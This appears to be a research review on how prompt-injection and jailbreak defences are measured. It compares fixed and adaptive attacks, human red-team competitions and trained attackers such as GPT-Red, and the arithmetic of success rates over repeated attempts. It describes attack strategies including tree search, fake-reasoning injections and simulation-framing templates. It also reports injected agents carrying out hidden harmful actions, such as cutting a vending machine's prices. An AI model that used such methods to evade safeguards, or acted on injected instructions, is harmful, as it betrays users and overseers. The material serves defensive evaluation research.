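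The search attack succeeded less often against some defences. Its success rate against PIGuard was 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini, and its rate against Spotlighting was 47% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per scenario, would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. They did not test CaMeL or other defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails.

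Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. Even within the table, the Protect AI rows exclude some goals that are impossible because the detector deletes the data the attacker wants. That may be why the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher with Protect AI (81%) than with no defence (75%).

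The comparison between the fixed and search columns is also complicated, because they differ in several ways at once. The fixed column uses one template, while the search column allows as many as 800 tries by an attacker that sees the results and writes its attacks for that particular target. Any of these differences could raise the success rate, and other experiments help to separate them.

### Defences built around known attacks

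Designers usually develop a defence using a collection of known attacks, and a fixed attacker often draws on the same collection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two resulting weaknesses. First, many defences judge whether incoming text resembles an injection, but the attacker controls that text and can reword it until it no longer resembles one, while keeping the same goal. Second, defences that train the model itself often use examples from a handful of templates, so the model learns to reject those styles of attack and may not recognise others.

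He and colleagues tested seven defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which were selected as vulnerable.

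An attack may not need to target a defence to get past it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) introduces a detector for unsafe inputs and tests it against an existing adaptive jailbreak. The jailbreak succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful behaviours on one model and 94% on another. The detector flagged none of the attempts, even though the attack had searched only for inputs that the model would not refuse and had ignored the detector's score. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar failure on HarmBench, where an adaptive jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended agent, 97.9% with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with a defence that looks up safety rules.

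Training on attacks can still help if the attacks keep changing. Nasr et al. note that training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised afresh during training. He et al. apply a similar idea to agents. They train on injections from an automated attacker that is rewarded for variety as well as success, and they teach the agent to check each action against the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting models, a much better result than for the defences used as comparisons. However, this result comes from the designers' own tests, and earlier defences had also looked strong when their designers tested them.

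### Feedback and the number of attempts

An adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts than a fixed one and learns from the replies. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They sent 300 HarmBench prompts once each to two small models, then gave an attacking model ten attempts at each of the same behaviours. On Qwen2.5-7B with no defence, the ASR by goal rose from 34.0% to 74.3%. Their strongest defence marks off the user's text, adds a safety reminder, and has the model review its own answer before releasing it. With that defence, the rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0%.

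On a random sample of 100 behaviours, they also ran an attacker that never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Qwen2.5-7B, goals reached of 100 | One fixed prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defence | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the rise came from trying again. Letting the attacker see the replies added only two goals without the defence and seven with it, and neither difference is statistically significant at this sample size.

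*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found a much larger effect of memory on stronger models. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds another user's password or a reviewer who must apply a score threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, with up to 15 rounds per contest. In an experiment on three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none of 36.

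The two experiments withheld different information from the attacker, which may explain much of the disagreement. Bayoumi and colleagues hid the target's replies, but their attacker apparently still had its own earlier prompts and could avoid repeating them. The attacker without memory in *Adaptive Adversaries* had neither the replies nor its earlier prompts. Knowing what has already failed may matter more than knowing how the target replied. The targets also differed, and an attacker has less to learn from a 7-billion-parameter model that a third of fixed prompts succeed against than from a leading model.

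A capable attacker still misses failures when its budget is small. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round of all 945 contests, the ASR was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and it was still rising when the contests ended. (These are revised figures; their ICML 2026 abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The first-round rates were near zero partly because the researchers adjusted the scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, so the contrast would probably be smaller on scenarios chosen without that aim.

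Some methods need far more computation than testers usually give them. GCG, the gradient attack, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, while a tree search that uses only the model's outputs succeeded 45.2% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to GCG being unstable under reasonable computing budgets. A low success rate from GCG is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even though it has full access to the model.

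A fixed test can also rank defences wrongly. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues found almost the same static attack success rate for a simple safety reminder (8.0%) and for Spotlighting (7.0%). With ten attempts, the rate rose to 16.3% for the reminder and 31.3% for Spotlighting. A developer using the static results could easily have chosen Spotlighting, which failed almost twice as often with ten attempts.

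### Attackers confined to one format

A fixed attacker usually presents its request in one format, such as a single message, a coded text or an open command. If a defence blocks that format, the test provides little evidence about the others. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard, which looks for text that reads like instructions, blocked every fixed injection on GPT-4o-mini. Their adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of attempts overall, from 17.3% on the most precise user requests to 54.2% on the most open-ended ones, where the injection could pass as ordinary data instead of looking like an instruction.

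An attacker limited to one long conversation can miss many of the failures that an attacker with fresh sessions finds. In the main test by Jain and colleagues, the attacker remembers earlier rounds, but each round opens a new session in which the target remembers nothing. On three scenarios, the ASR with this setup was 57.4%. It fell to 31.5% when the target also remembered the earlier rounds, and was 14.8% when the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation.

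The largest recent comparison of formats on leading models comes from AI4I, the Italian institute whose near-zero results for fixed templates appeared earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. Open-weight models with their refusals removed served as attackers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it.

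| Attack | Learns from replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (partial coverage) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rates are per attempt, and a whole tree search counts as one attempt. The rows are not quite comparable, because the fixed disguises made six attempts at each request and the tree search made only one. But the tree search also did better when counted by request. Even if all 80 successes of the fixed disguises against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, they would cover only 1.0% of the 7,826 requests, compared with 8.5% for the tree search.

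Franco concludes that adaptive attacks clearly beat static ones, but much of the difference between the top and bottom rows seems to come from the kind of attack. Persuasion uses no feedback, yet against Fable 5.1 it did nearly as well as the tree search. About half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step, before the attacker had any replies to learn from. The fixed disguises mostly change how a request is written, while the more successful attacks change its apparent purpose. An attacker limited to disguises would miss the failures that those attacks find, however many attempts it made.

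Feedback seems to have mattered more against Fable 5, where the tree search succeeded twelve times as often as persuasion. The models differ partly because some replied more often than others. Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew a response, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1.

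Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two targets, so Fable 5.1's higher rates may partly reflect a better attacker. The tests also left out the monitoring and output filters of a deployed product, which would lower the rates.

### Attacks made for another target

Attacks often depend on details of the system the attacker developed them against. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed each one once against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked.

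In a larger replay, Jain and colleagues reran 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, but in 11.8% against the other two models. A tester who had collected these attacks from one model and used them as a fixed set on another would usually have seen a low success rate, however vulnerable the second model actually was.

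Transfer also depends on direction. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a similar pattern across 13 leading models. Attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Opus was an exception in *Adaptive Adversaries*. It was the most robust of the three models, yet sequences that had worked on it succeeded against Gemini in only 3 of 36 trials.

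Attacks that work on weak or outdated models are easy to find but tend to fail on newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that injections optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, while a tree search with direct access to GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time. A static set of attacks that have beaten strong models should give a tighter lower bound on the attack success rate, at least until developers start training against it.

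### How powerful an attacker should a test assume?

Nasr and colleagues want a test to measure the defence rather than the attacker's resources, even though real attackers don't have unlimited computing power, the defence's design documents and hundreds of free attempts. They cite a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Details of a defence can leak, and computing power gets cheaper, so a defence that relies on the attacker lacking either may not last.

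The attacks also needed fewer resources than the objection assumes. In scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate against MELON with no information about the defence, and 95% with a description of it. Ma and colleagues' attacker, which had no access to internals or information about which defence was in use, needed six rounds to get past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 28% of cases. Bayoumi and colleagues attacked each behaviour in about four minutes, running the attacker and target on a single consumer graphics card.

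The objection weakens particular rates more than the general finding. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, they gave the search the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. Ma and colleagues also point out that people often helped produce the attacks in that study, which makes them hard to reproduce. Their own weaker attacker got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AgentDojo, its success rate never exceeded 11% against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, which restrict what the agent can do, for any kind of user request they compared. These lower rates are the relevant ones for a developer whose threat model allows only attackers of that kind.

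A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks, and they call detectors useful but limited. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports that an adaptive attack defeats its detector, and claims only that the detector can detect new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to it.

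## Are human red teams still better than automated attackers?

For several years, skilled people reliably found failures that automated attackers missed. Evidence since 2025 is more mixed, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models succeeded in over six times as many scenarios as human red teamers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers counted successes and how much effort each side could put in.

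### Skilled people against standard attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) made an early comparison between hired expert red teamers, who used an ordinary chat window, and six automated attacks on four defences. The experts had an attack success rate above 70% on HarmBench behaviours, against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain five or six prompts on average.

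The human experts could build up to a request over several messages, which few automated attacks of the time could do. Designers had also mostly tested the defences against single-message attacks. The comparison therefore changed both the attacker and the format, and a program able to hold a conversation might have closed part of the gap.

Nasr and colleagues later compared human attackers with an automated search on the same tasks. In their online competition, more than 500 participants wrote prompt injections for tasks from AgentDojo, against ten models and five defences. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running. The researchers had also run their automated search on 29 of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

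That result compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues point out that their search varies a lot from run to run and would probably benefit from several fresh starts, which the crowd effectively had. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. But the search had information that participants lacked, including the confidence scores of the detectors it had to evade.

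The competition is good evidence that hundreds of people can find attacks that one automated search misses, but weak evidence about a typical skilled person. The best of three people and one run of a program differed by two scenarios, which could easily be chance.

### Near zero by submission, 100% by scenario

Most submissions in the same competition failed. Against the defence MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, and 2.4% on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Against Spotlighting, the success rate on GPT-5 Mini was 0.4% at low reasoning and 0.9% at medium.

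These rates are compatible with the crowd's 100% success rate, which counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. For example, if 300 people each make ten submissions per scenario, and one of the 3,000 submissions in each scenario works, the success rate is 0.03% by submission and 100% by scenario.

The success rate per submission also depends heavily on who takes part. Nasr and colleagues note that open competitions attract many inexperienced people, and that some participants submit the same prompt repeatedly, possibly with a script. The scoring rule may have added failures too. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. Someone who had succeeded therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which would fail.

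Some of the results make little sense as measurements of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so it is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The two groups of submissions probably differed in who wrote them, or in how much the writers had already learned. An average success rate over such a crowd can be an extremely loose lower bound.

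### Two large public competitions

Gray Swan's public competitions were larger and had support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from spring 2025, which allowed both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe another from late 2025, which allowed only injections. (CAISI's findings about which attacks transfer between models come from this later competition.)

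| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Scenarios | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 22 | 44 | $171,800 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 | 41 | $40,000 |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each. In the first competition, that was enough for participants to break every model on every target behaviour.

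The second was harder. Participants controlled part of a single outside source, such as an email or a file, and in most scenarios the agent also had to carry out the harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that count towards the main results, but broke Opus in only 13 (35%) despite about 12,000 attempts, so a crowd does not always reach 100%.

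Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to bring about. Real attackers usually know less, so they would probably succeed less often. But the rates are not an upper bound on vulnerability in the sense defined earlier, since a better attacker could have succeeded more often under the same rules.

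Hundreds of people took part, but the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. One person created 63 nearly identical attacks from a template that presents the situation to the agent as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the competition might have recorded noticeably lower attack success rates on several models.

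Participants also learned as they went. The organisers of the spring competition added OpenAI's o3 late, after participants had had weeks to practise on other models, and warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it.

### Scripts against typing by hand

The security firm Dreadnode runs Crucible, a site where people try to extract secrets from protected language models or otherwise get around their rules. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's challenges. They counted each user's attempts at a challenge as one result, either solved or unsolved. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

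The "automated" attackers were people who had chosen to write or run scripts, so the study compares people with and without such tools. Of the 347 pairs that involved automation, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

Users chose their own method, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. People who can script an attack may be more skilled or more determined anyway. Mulla and colleagues point out that users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in minutes, so automation was more common on hard challenges. That would tend to lower automation's success rate and hide some of its advantage.

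The number of attempts is a larger problem for the comparison. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so automated sessions could succeed more often even if each attempt was much less likely to work. The researchers also used the number of requests to sort the sessions, first labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then training a classifier partly on those labels. A user who gave up after three messages would therefore typically count as a manual failure.

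One automated session succeeded in getting a hidden database table only on its 614th request. In another challenge, someone working by hand got the model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as part of a guessing game. Among solved challenges, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, although people tended to solve the easier challenges by hand.

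### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios from the late-2025 competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers, both against GPT-5.1.

The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the training. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each valid injection that worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find others. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its recent production models.

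During a test, GPT-Red writes an injection, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises it. It can also write programs that test many variants at once. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and it often sees how likely the target was to produce each word. After these trials, it submits one final attack. The 84% therefore comes from attacks that GPT-Red could first test on the same model.

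Wallace and colleagues separate some of the causes by testing GPT-5.5 without the special training. When it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, it did about as well as people. It did considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

The effort on the two sides was very different. Participants in the original competition shared $40,000 in prizes and divided their time among 13 models. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave. GPT-Red's training run was on the scale of a commercial model's. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of queries per scenario for GPT-Red, and the text of the paper says only that the number is limited.

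Neither text explains how OpenAI counted the 13% for people, but figures from the original competition make two readings unlikely:

- It is probably not the rate by attempt, because the highest rate by attempt for any model in the competition was 8.5%.
- It is probably not the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later built a benchmark with at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and 109 of its attacks come from GPT-5.1. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios, which is 32% even of all 41.

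A third reading, which fits the paper better, is that the 13% is the share of individual human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them in its own copy of the competition. Wallace and colleagues describe taking scenarios that came with human-written attacks, removing those attacks and having a model write new ones, and they refer to the *average* success rate of people. If this reading is right, the paper compares attacks that GPT-Red had just tuned on GPT-5.1 with human attacks that nobody was still tuning, some perhaps written for other models. Rerunning attacks also loses some successes, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often failed the second time even on the model they had originally worked on.

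GPT-Red's result doesn't depend on how OpenAI counted the human attacks. If the judging was accurate, an attacker with GPT-Red's resources can succeed against GPT-5.1 in at least 84% of these scenarios. This high lower bound shows how far below the model's true vulnerability a rate from human attackers can be. The size of GPT-Red's lead over people is much less certain. When results are counted by scenario, people succeeded in at least 32% of scenarios, and probably more, because GPT-5.1 was not available for the whole competition.

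### How people can score both 100% and 13%

The 100% from Nasr and colleagues describes a whole crowd, while OpenAI's 13% seems to describe an average attack. A crowd can do far better than its average member. If each of 30 people independently has a 13% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.87³⁰ ≈ 98%.

Real attackers share ideas and get stuck on the same scenarios, so their combined success rate would usually be lower than if they were independent. Still, the same group of people could easily have an average success rate of 13% and a combined rate near 100% on the same day.

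| Comparison | What counts as a human success | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, everyone together | Any participant breaks the scenario | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | One person breaks the scenario | 75% | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user solves the challenge by hand | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI | Not stated, probably one attack working | 13% | 84% |

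The tests also differed in their tasks, target models and automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo tasks and several models, while OpenAI used a different set of scenarios and only GPT-5.1. The search used an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write its attacks, while OpenAI had trained GPT-Red specifically for attacking. No published test has checked, but GPT-Red might well have beaten the best individual in the competition, and a large, well-paid crowd might well have broken most of OpenAI's scenarios.

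The combined rate is the more useful lower bound if the threat model allows that many people and attempts. A developer worried about one opportunistic attacker needs the distribution of individual results, which neither the 100% nor the 13% figure shows.

### When the target has trained against the attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections succeed against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of the time. In a direct injection, the attacker writes the user's message and tries to override the developer's instructions, so these attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to the injections discussed so far. The rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI kept out of training.

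The 0.05% is a valid lower bound on the model's vulnerability to a single attempt, but the true figure could be almost anything higher. Training a model on an attacker's output directly reduces that attacker's success rate. It may also reduce the best possible attacker's success rate, but we can't tell by how much from the measured rate. GPT-5.6 may have become much harder to manipulate in general, or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write.

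Other tests suggest some of both. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the injection competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. These scenarios were not part of the training, so the model had learned more than a list of known attacks. But Wallace and colleagues also held back the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole datasets and the entire field of coding agents. On these tests, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded. Some of those successes may be scoring errors, and OpenAI had chosen many of the attacks because they were strong, so the rates don't describe an average attempt. Still, they are at least 200 times higher than 0.05%.

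Attacks written by people also became outdated. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks in the dataset from the late-2025 competition except one, whose success OpenAI attributes to a grading error. The people who wrote them had been inventive and had adapted to the models of the time, but the attacks were replayed without being adapted to GPT-5.6.

At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues saved the attacker and the defender at several points in one training run and matched the versions against each other. Early attackers did poorly, and later ones did better against nearly every version of the defender. A version of GPT-Red trained further against GPT-5.6 might therefore find many failures that the current one misses, and so might skilled people given several weeks with GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers and says it will continue to use human and outside red teams.

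### Will people fall behind as models improve?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict how human attackers will fare against future models. They trained models not to refuse to attack other models, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using four published jailbreak methods. For each pair, they measured the share of 50 HarmBench behaviours that the attacker elicited at least once, usually with a limit of 25 attempts, and kept the result of the most successful method.

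They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were usually harder to break. The success rate depended mainly on the gap between the two:

logit(ASR) = *k* × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*

Here *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's test scores as fractions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The median fit across targets was *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The curve is S-shaped, and success falls quickly once the target scores higher than the attacker.

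To make a forecast for people, Panfilov and colleagues treated a human red teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR by goal for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |

Under this model, human red teaming gradually stops working as targets become more capable than people. Low success rates from human testers would become weaker evidence that a system is secure, because stronger models could still attack it successfully.

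The forecast relies on several doubtful assumptions. No person took part in the experiments, so the human attacker's success is estimated from a curve fitted to language models. An MMLU-Pro score is also a rough measure of attacking skill. Scores on the social science parts of the test predicted attack success better than scores on the science and engineering parts, which may mean that understanding people matters more than technical knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues note that people keep learning and reuse tricks on new targets, whereas the forecast treats their ability as fixed. Real attackers can also use the latest models as tools, so their effective ability may rise along with that of their targets.

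Training either the target or the attacker can shift results away from the curve. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues warned that a specially trained attacker might also do better than its score predicted, and GPT-Red seems to be an example. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

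Evidence from human attackers gives the forecast little support so far. Across the 13 models in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its ASR (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but people succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often as against Kimi. Robustness also had little consistent connection with capability in the spring 2025 competition. With so few models, a moderate effect would be easy to miss. The competitions also tested injections, while the forecast concerns jailbreaks. For now, how a developer trains a model seems to predict its resistance to human attackers better than the model's general ability does.

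### What do people add?

Programs can also have most of the advantages that people have shown in these tests, including the ability to adapt. OpenAI, in its account of defending its Atlas browser, argues that reinforcement learning resembles the way human attackers work, because both try strategies and repeat what succeeds. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of adapting within a single attack by giving the same language model the same number of queries, either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could see earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

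Differences in effort explain much of the rest. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues made many independent starts, while the automated search made one. On Crucible, people using scripts made dozens of times as many attempts per session as people typing by hand. Before interpreting a comparison between humans and automation, it helps to check how many attempts, hours and attackers each side had.

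Human and automated attackers both vary widely in skill. A few dozen participants produced most of the successes in the late-2025 competition, and special training made GPT-Red a much stronger attacker than the model it started from. An inexperienced volunteer is likely to give a weaker lower bound than GPT-Red, and an expert may give a stronger one than a badly configured automated search.

Human red teams may still try a wider variety of attacks, because their members know different things, while a trained attacker can settle on one method. In early experiments at OpenAI, attackers that trained against a single defender often did this, so the company used several defenders. Panfilov and colleagues mention techniques that people discovered and automated methods had not produced on their own, such as spreading a request over several turns. They add that programs with access to a model's internals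 find effective but unnatural inputs that people rarely think of.

It is hard to tell whether people or automated attackers find new kinds of attack first. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But participants in the spring 2025 competition had already used fake reasoning against several models, and it was the most successful strategy in the competition later that year. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate, and it may well have arrived at the idea independently, which would show that automated training can rediscover attacks that people invent.

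The clearest human contribution is finding new attack routes and harms, which success rates largely don't measure. In most of these comparisons, researchers had already chosen the goal and where the attacker could put its text, so someone who noticed that an agent trusts a file nobody had considered, or thought of a harm missing from the list, would get no credit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own result, saying that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

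OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. People chose the target, described it to GPT-Red and set three goals, one of which was to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red tried out its attacks in a simulation and then achieved all three goals on the real machine.

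## How does the rate change with the number of attempts?

The results of many of the comparisons between people and programs depended on how many attempts each side made. ASR@k, the share of goals reached at least once in *k* attempts, makes that number explicit. How fast ASR@k grows with *k* depends less on the average success rate than on how the successes are spread over the goals.

### From one goal to many

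Suppose that each attempt at a single goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other attempts. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A 95% chance requires 299 attempts. For small *p*, it requires roughly 3/*p* attempts.

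By the same arithmetic, a tester who fails 100 times at a goal can rule out only values of *p* above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If *p* were 3%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

A test has many goals. If some are harder than others, putting their average *p* into the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, one goal might have a *p* of 19% and another a *p* of 1%, which gives an average of 10%.

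| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier goal (p = 19%) | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| Harder goal (p = 1%) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| True ASR@k, the mean of the two | 10% | 49% | 82% |
| Formula applied to the average *p* | 10% | 65% | 100% |

The shortcut overstates the rate because ASR@k counts each goal only once. Repeated successes on the easy goal raise the average *p* but add nothing to ASR@k, and they don't make the hard goal easier. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in *p* (its slope falls as *p* rises), so by Jensen's inequality its mean across goals is never more than its value at the mean *p*. The two are equal only if *k* is 1 or all goals are equally hard. The correct order is to apply the formula to each goal and then average.

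### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

A well-known set of figures from 2025 shows how large this error can be. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic included results from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. ART is a static set of attacks that worked on several models in Gray Swan's public arena. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. (Anthropic charts indirect prompt injections both separately and together with direct attacks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which chart the figures come from.)

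The table compares these rates with three simple models of how hard the goals are. The last two are only illustrations, chosen to come close to the reported rates.

| Attempts | Reported | Every goal at 4.7% | 60% of goals at 7.8%, the rest at zero | 60% of goals at 7.8%, the rest at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 60.0% | 63.8% |
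| 1,000 | Not reported | 100% | 60.0% | 85.3% |

With ten attempts, the formula applied to 4.7% overestimates the success rate by less than five percentage points. With 100, it predicts that the attacks will achieve almost every goal, but they failed on more than a third. The other two models stay close to the reported rates up to 100 attempts, but their predictions for 1,000 attempts differ by 25 percentage points. The reported rates therefore don't show whether these attacks could achieve the remaining goals with more attempts or can't achieve them at all.

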